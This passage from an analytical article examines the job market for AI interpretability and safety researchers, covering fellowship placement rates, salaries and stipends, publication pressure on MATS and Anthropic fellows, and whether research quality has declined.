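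A surplus of applicants would raise standards, but so would the shortage of supervisors, since a lab that can take only a few juniors will be selective. Kidd said that a MATS fellowship is often not enough to get a job unless it ends with a strong piece of work.

The bar looks lower for people who train inside a lab. Anthropic says that over 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer, and has separately said that over 35% joined. If both figures describe the same cohorts, roughly one in eight people with an offer turned it down, which suggests that at least some of them had a choice of jobs.

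### Pay

The salaries below are Kidd's estimates from the same January 2026 interview, and those for senior lab staff are guesses. The stipends come from MATS and Rumage, and the yearly equivalents assume 52 weeks of pay.

| Position | Pay |
|---|---|
| MATS fellow | $1,600 a week (about $83,000 a year), plus housing |
| Anthropic fellow | $3,850 a week (about $200,000 a year) |
| Research scientist at FAR AI | roughly $100,000 to $170,000 a year |
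| Most roles at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models | over $300,000 a year |
| Junior software engineer at a frontier lab | about $350,000 a year |
| Mid-level or senior safety researcher at a frontier lab | probably over $1 million a year |

Kidd said that safety staff at frontier labs earn the same as their colleagues outside safety. People at nonprofits usually earn less, because nonprofits have less money to spend and no shares to give them. These comparisons are not specific to interpretability.

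Salaries can stay high despite a surplus of applicants if employers are short of supervisors, because lower pay doesn't reduce the supervision a new hire needs. Suppose a manager has time for one more person. An experienced candidate would do work worth $1 million a year to the lab and costs $350,000, so the lab gains $650,000. A beginner would do work worth $500,000, so the lab would gain more from the experienced candidate even if the beginner worked for nothing.

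An experienced candidate could also work on a commercial AI product, at the same lab or a rival, so the safety team has to match what those jobs pay. Competition for such people can keep salaries high even when many beginners are looking for work. Salary figures also leave out everyone who didn't get a job.

Stipends are better evidence of whether there is a surplus of beginners, because they are what beginners receive. After the summer 2023 programme, MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour. The alumni it surveyed said they would have taken part for $13.50 an hour on average, and 35% would have done so for nothing. The savings paid to train about 18 more fellows.

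This is weaker evidence of a plentiful supply of willing newcomers than it seems, because some of those alumni had savings, other funding or a job to return to, and they were judging the programme after it had gone well for them. The cut also didn't last. The current stipend works out at $40 an hour for a 12-week programme, the same rate as in 2023, though it buys less now. MATS's computing budget has risen from $12,000 to $24,000 per fellow since January 2026. A funder that thought it had too many trainees would have little reason to pay for either increase.

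Kidd's figures can't show whether competition has pushed pay down, because nearly all of them are for one date. His only earlier figure, about $370,000 for a newcomer to a lab a couple of years before, is too rough to establish a trend, and he thought pay had risen since. Measuring the effect of competition would require comparing entry-level interpretability salaries with those for similar machine-learning jobs over several years.

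### The pressure to publish

Newcomers have good reason to want a paper quickly. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, over 60% of fellows named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety, making it the most commonly named obstacle. When Anthropic launched its fellowship, it aimed for every fellow to finish with a first-author or joint first-author paper.

Pressure to publish can improve research as well as damage it. A fellow who has to write a paper must finish something, explain it and let reviewers criticise it. MATS noticed that fewer fellows were worried about their publication record at the end of its winter 2023–24 programme than at the start. The number had risen during the previous summer's programme. MATS thought the difference arose because the winter fellows had concentrated on one publishable project instead of repeatedly changing direction.

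Any damage to research quality would come from the choices fellows make when time runs out. With two weeks left, for example, a fellow could repeat the main experiment on a second model or write up the result from the first. If the result doesn't appear in the second model, the fellow may have no paper to show employers, a risk that matters less to someone with a permanent job.

One MATS mentor found most of the projects at a recent poster session fairly shallow, with few fellows trying to understand deeply how intelligence works. The mentor thought this was because fellows' careers gain most from work that others can easily recognise, even when their mentors want them to spend their time thinking. For the next cohort, the mentor looked for people who would be happy to think for three months without feeling they had to produce anything.

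This is the most direct claim of a link between careers and research quality, but it is one person's impression from a quick look at posters on many subjects. The mentor also acknowledged that deep work is hard to complete in three months, which would be true regardless of fellows' job prospects.

### Whether interpretability papers got worse

Interpretability has attracted more work. The first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, held at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, received more than 140 papers. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the 2026 event, reports that over 600 people attended the second workshop in December 2025. We can't calculate a growth rate from these figures because one counts papers and the other counts attendees.

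Submission counts are also a weak measure of research quality. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* states that the organisers welcomed work at any stage, including unpublished work, papers under review elsewhere and papers the main conference had already accepted. A rise in submissions could therefore come from rushed drafts or from strong papers already submitted or accepted elsewhere. A workshop's acceptance rate would be hard to interpret for the same reason, and it also depends on how much space the organisers have for posters.

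A more specific complaint came up in an online argument about whom MATS should admit. One commenter had said that the field mainly needs people who can execute ideas, because most senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can carry out. A former participant in the winter 2023–24 programme disagreed, and estimated that a third to a half of that cohort's projects were in mechanistic interpretability. Strong engineers were taking on these projects, the participant said, without the skills to judge how useful the work was, and relied instead on a few senior researchers. The former participant thought the field would have been meaningfully worse off if this had continued, and credited MATS with reducing interpretability's share afterwards.

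Another commenter doubted that senior researchers had so many good ideas, because ideas likely to solve the whole alignment problem still seemed scarce. Both views could be right, since a field can have many reasonable experiments to run and still lack a plan for turning the results into substantial progress.

The clearest disappointment in interpretability research, the poor performance of sparse autoencoders on some practical tasks, can't be blamed on desperate job-seekers. Although newcomers co-wrote many of the papers, established researchers had chosen the method, and some of the same people ran the tests that showed its limits. This was a promising idea that didn't work out, which happens in healthy fields too. Nanda's complaint that papers often don't check how many false alarms a detector raises is closer to a charge of low standards, but he didn't say that the problem was getting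 worse or that junior authors were more to blame.

The citation record is more favourable, at least for MATS's work as a whole. MATS reports more than 215 publications, over 17,000 citations and an h-index of 59, meaning 59 papers have at least 59 citations each. If those figures all describe the same papers, that is more than a quarter of them. But citations measure attention, and researchers also cite papers to correct them. Any effect of a crowded job market would also show up in the recent papers, which have had the least time to be cited.

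Publication rates have the same problem. About 60% of the fellows whose latest placement was the main summer 2025 programme or its extension had a publication by May 2026, compared with 14% of those from January 2026, who had had only a few months to publish.

To test whether competition for jobs has lowered research quality, independent researchers could repeat a sample of experiments from interpretability papers published over several years. If it has, results from authors who were looking for work should fail more often than those from authors with secure jobs, after allowing for experience, and the gap should widen in years with more applicants per post. A general rise in failures across both groups would point to another cause, such as a fashionable method that didn't work.
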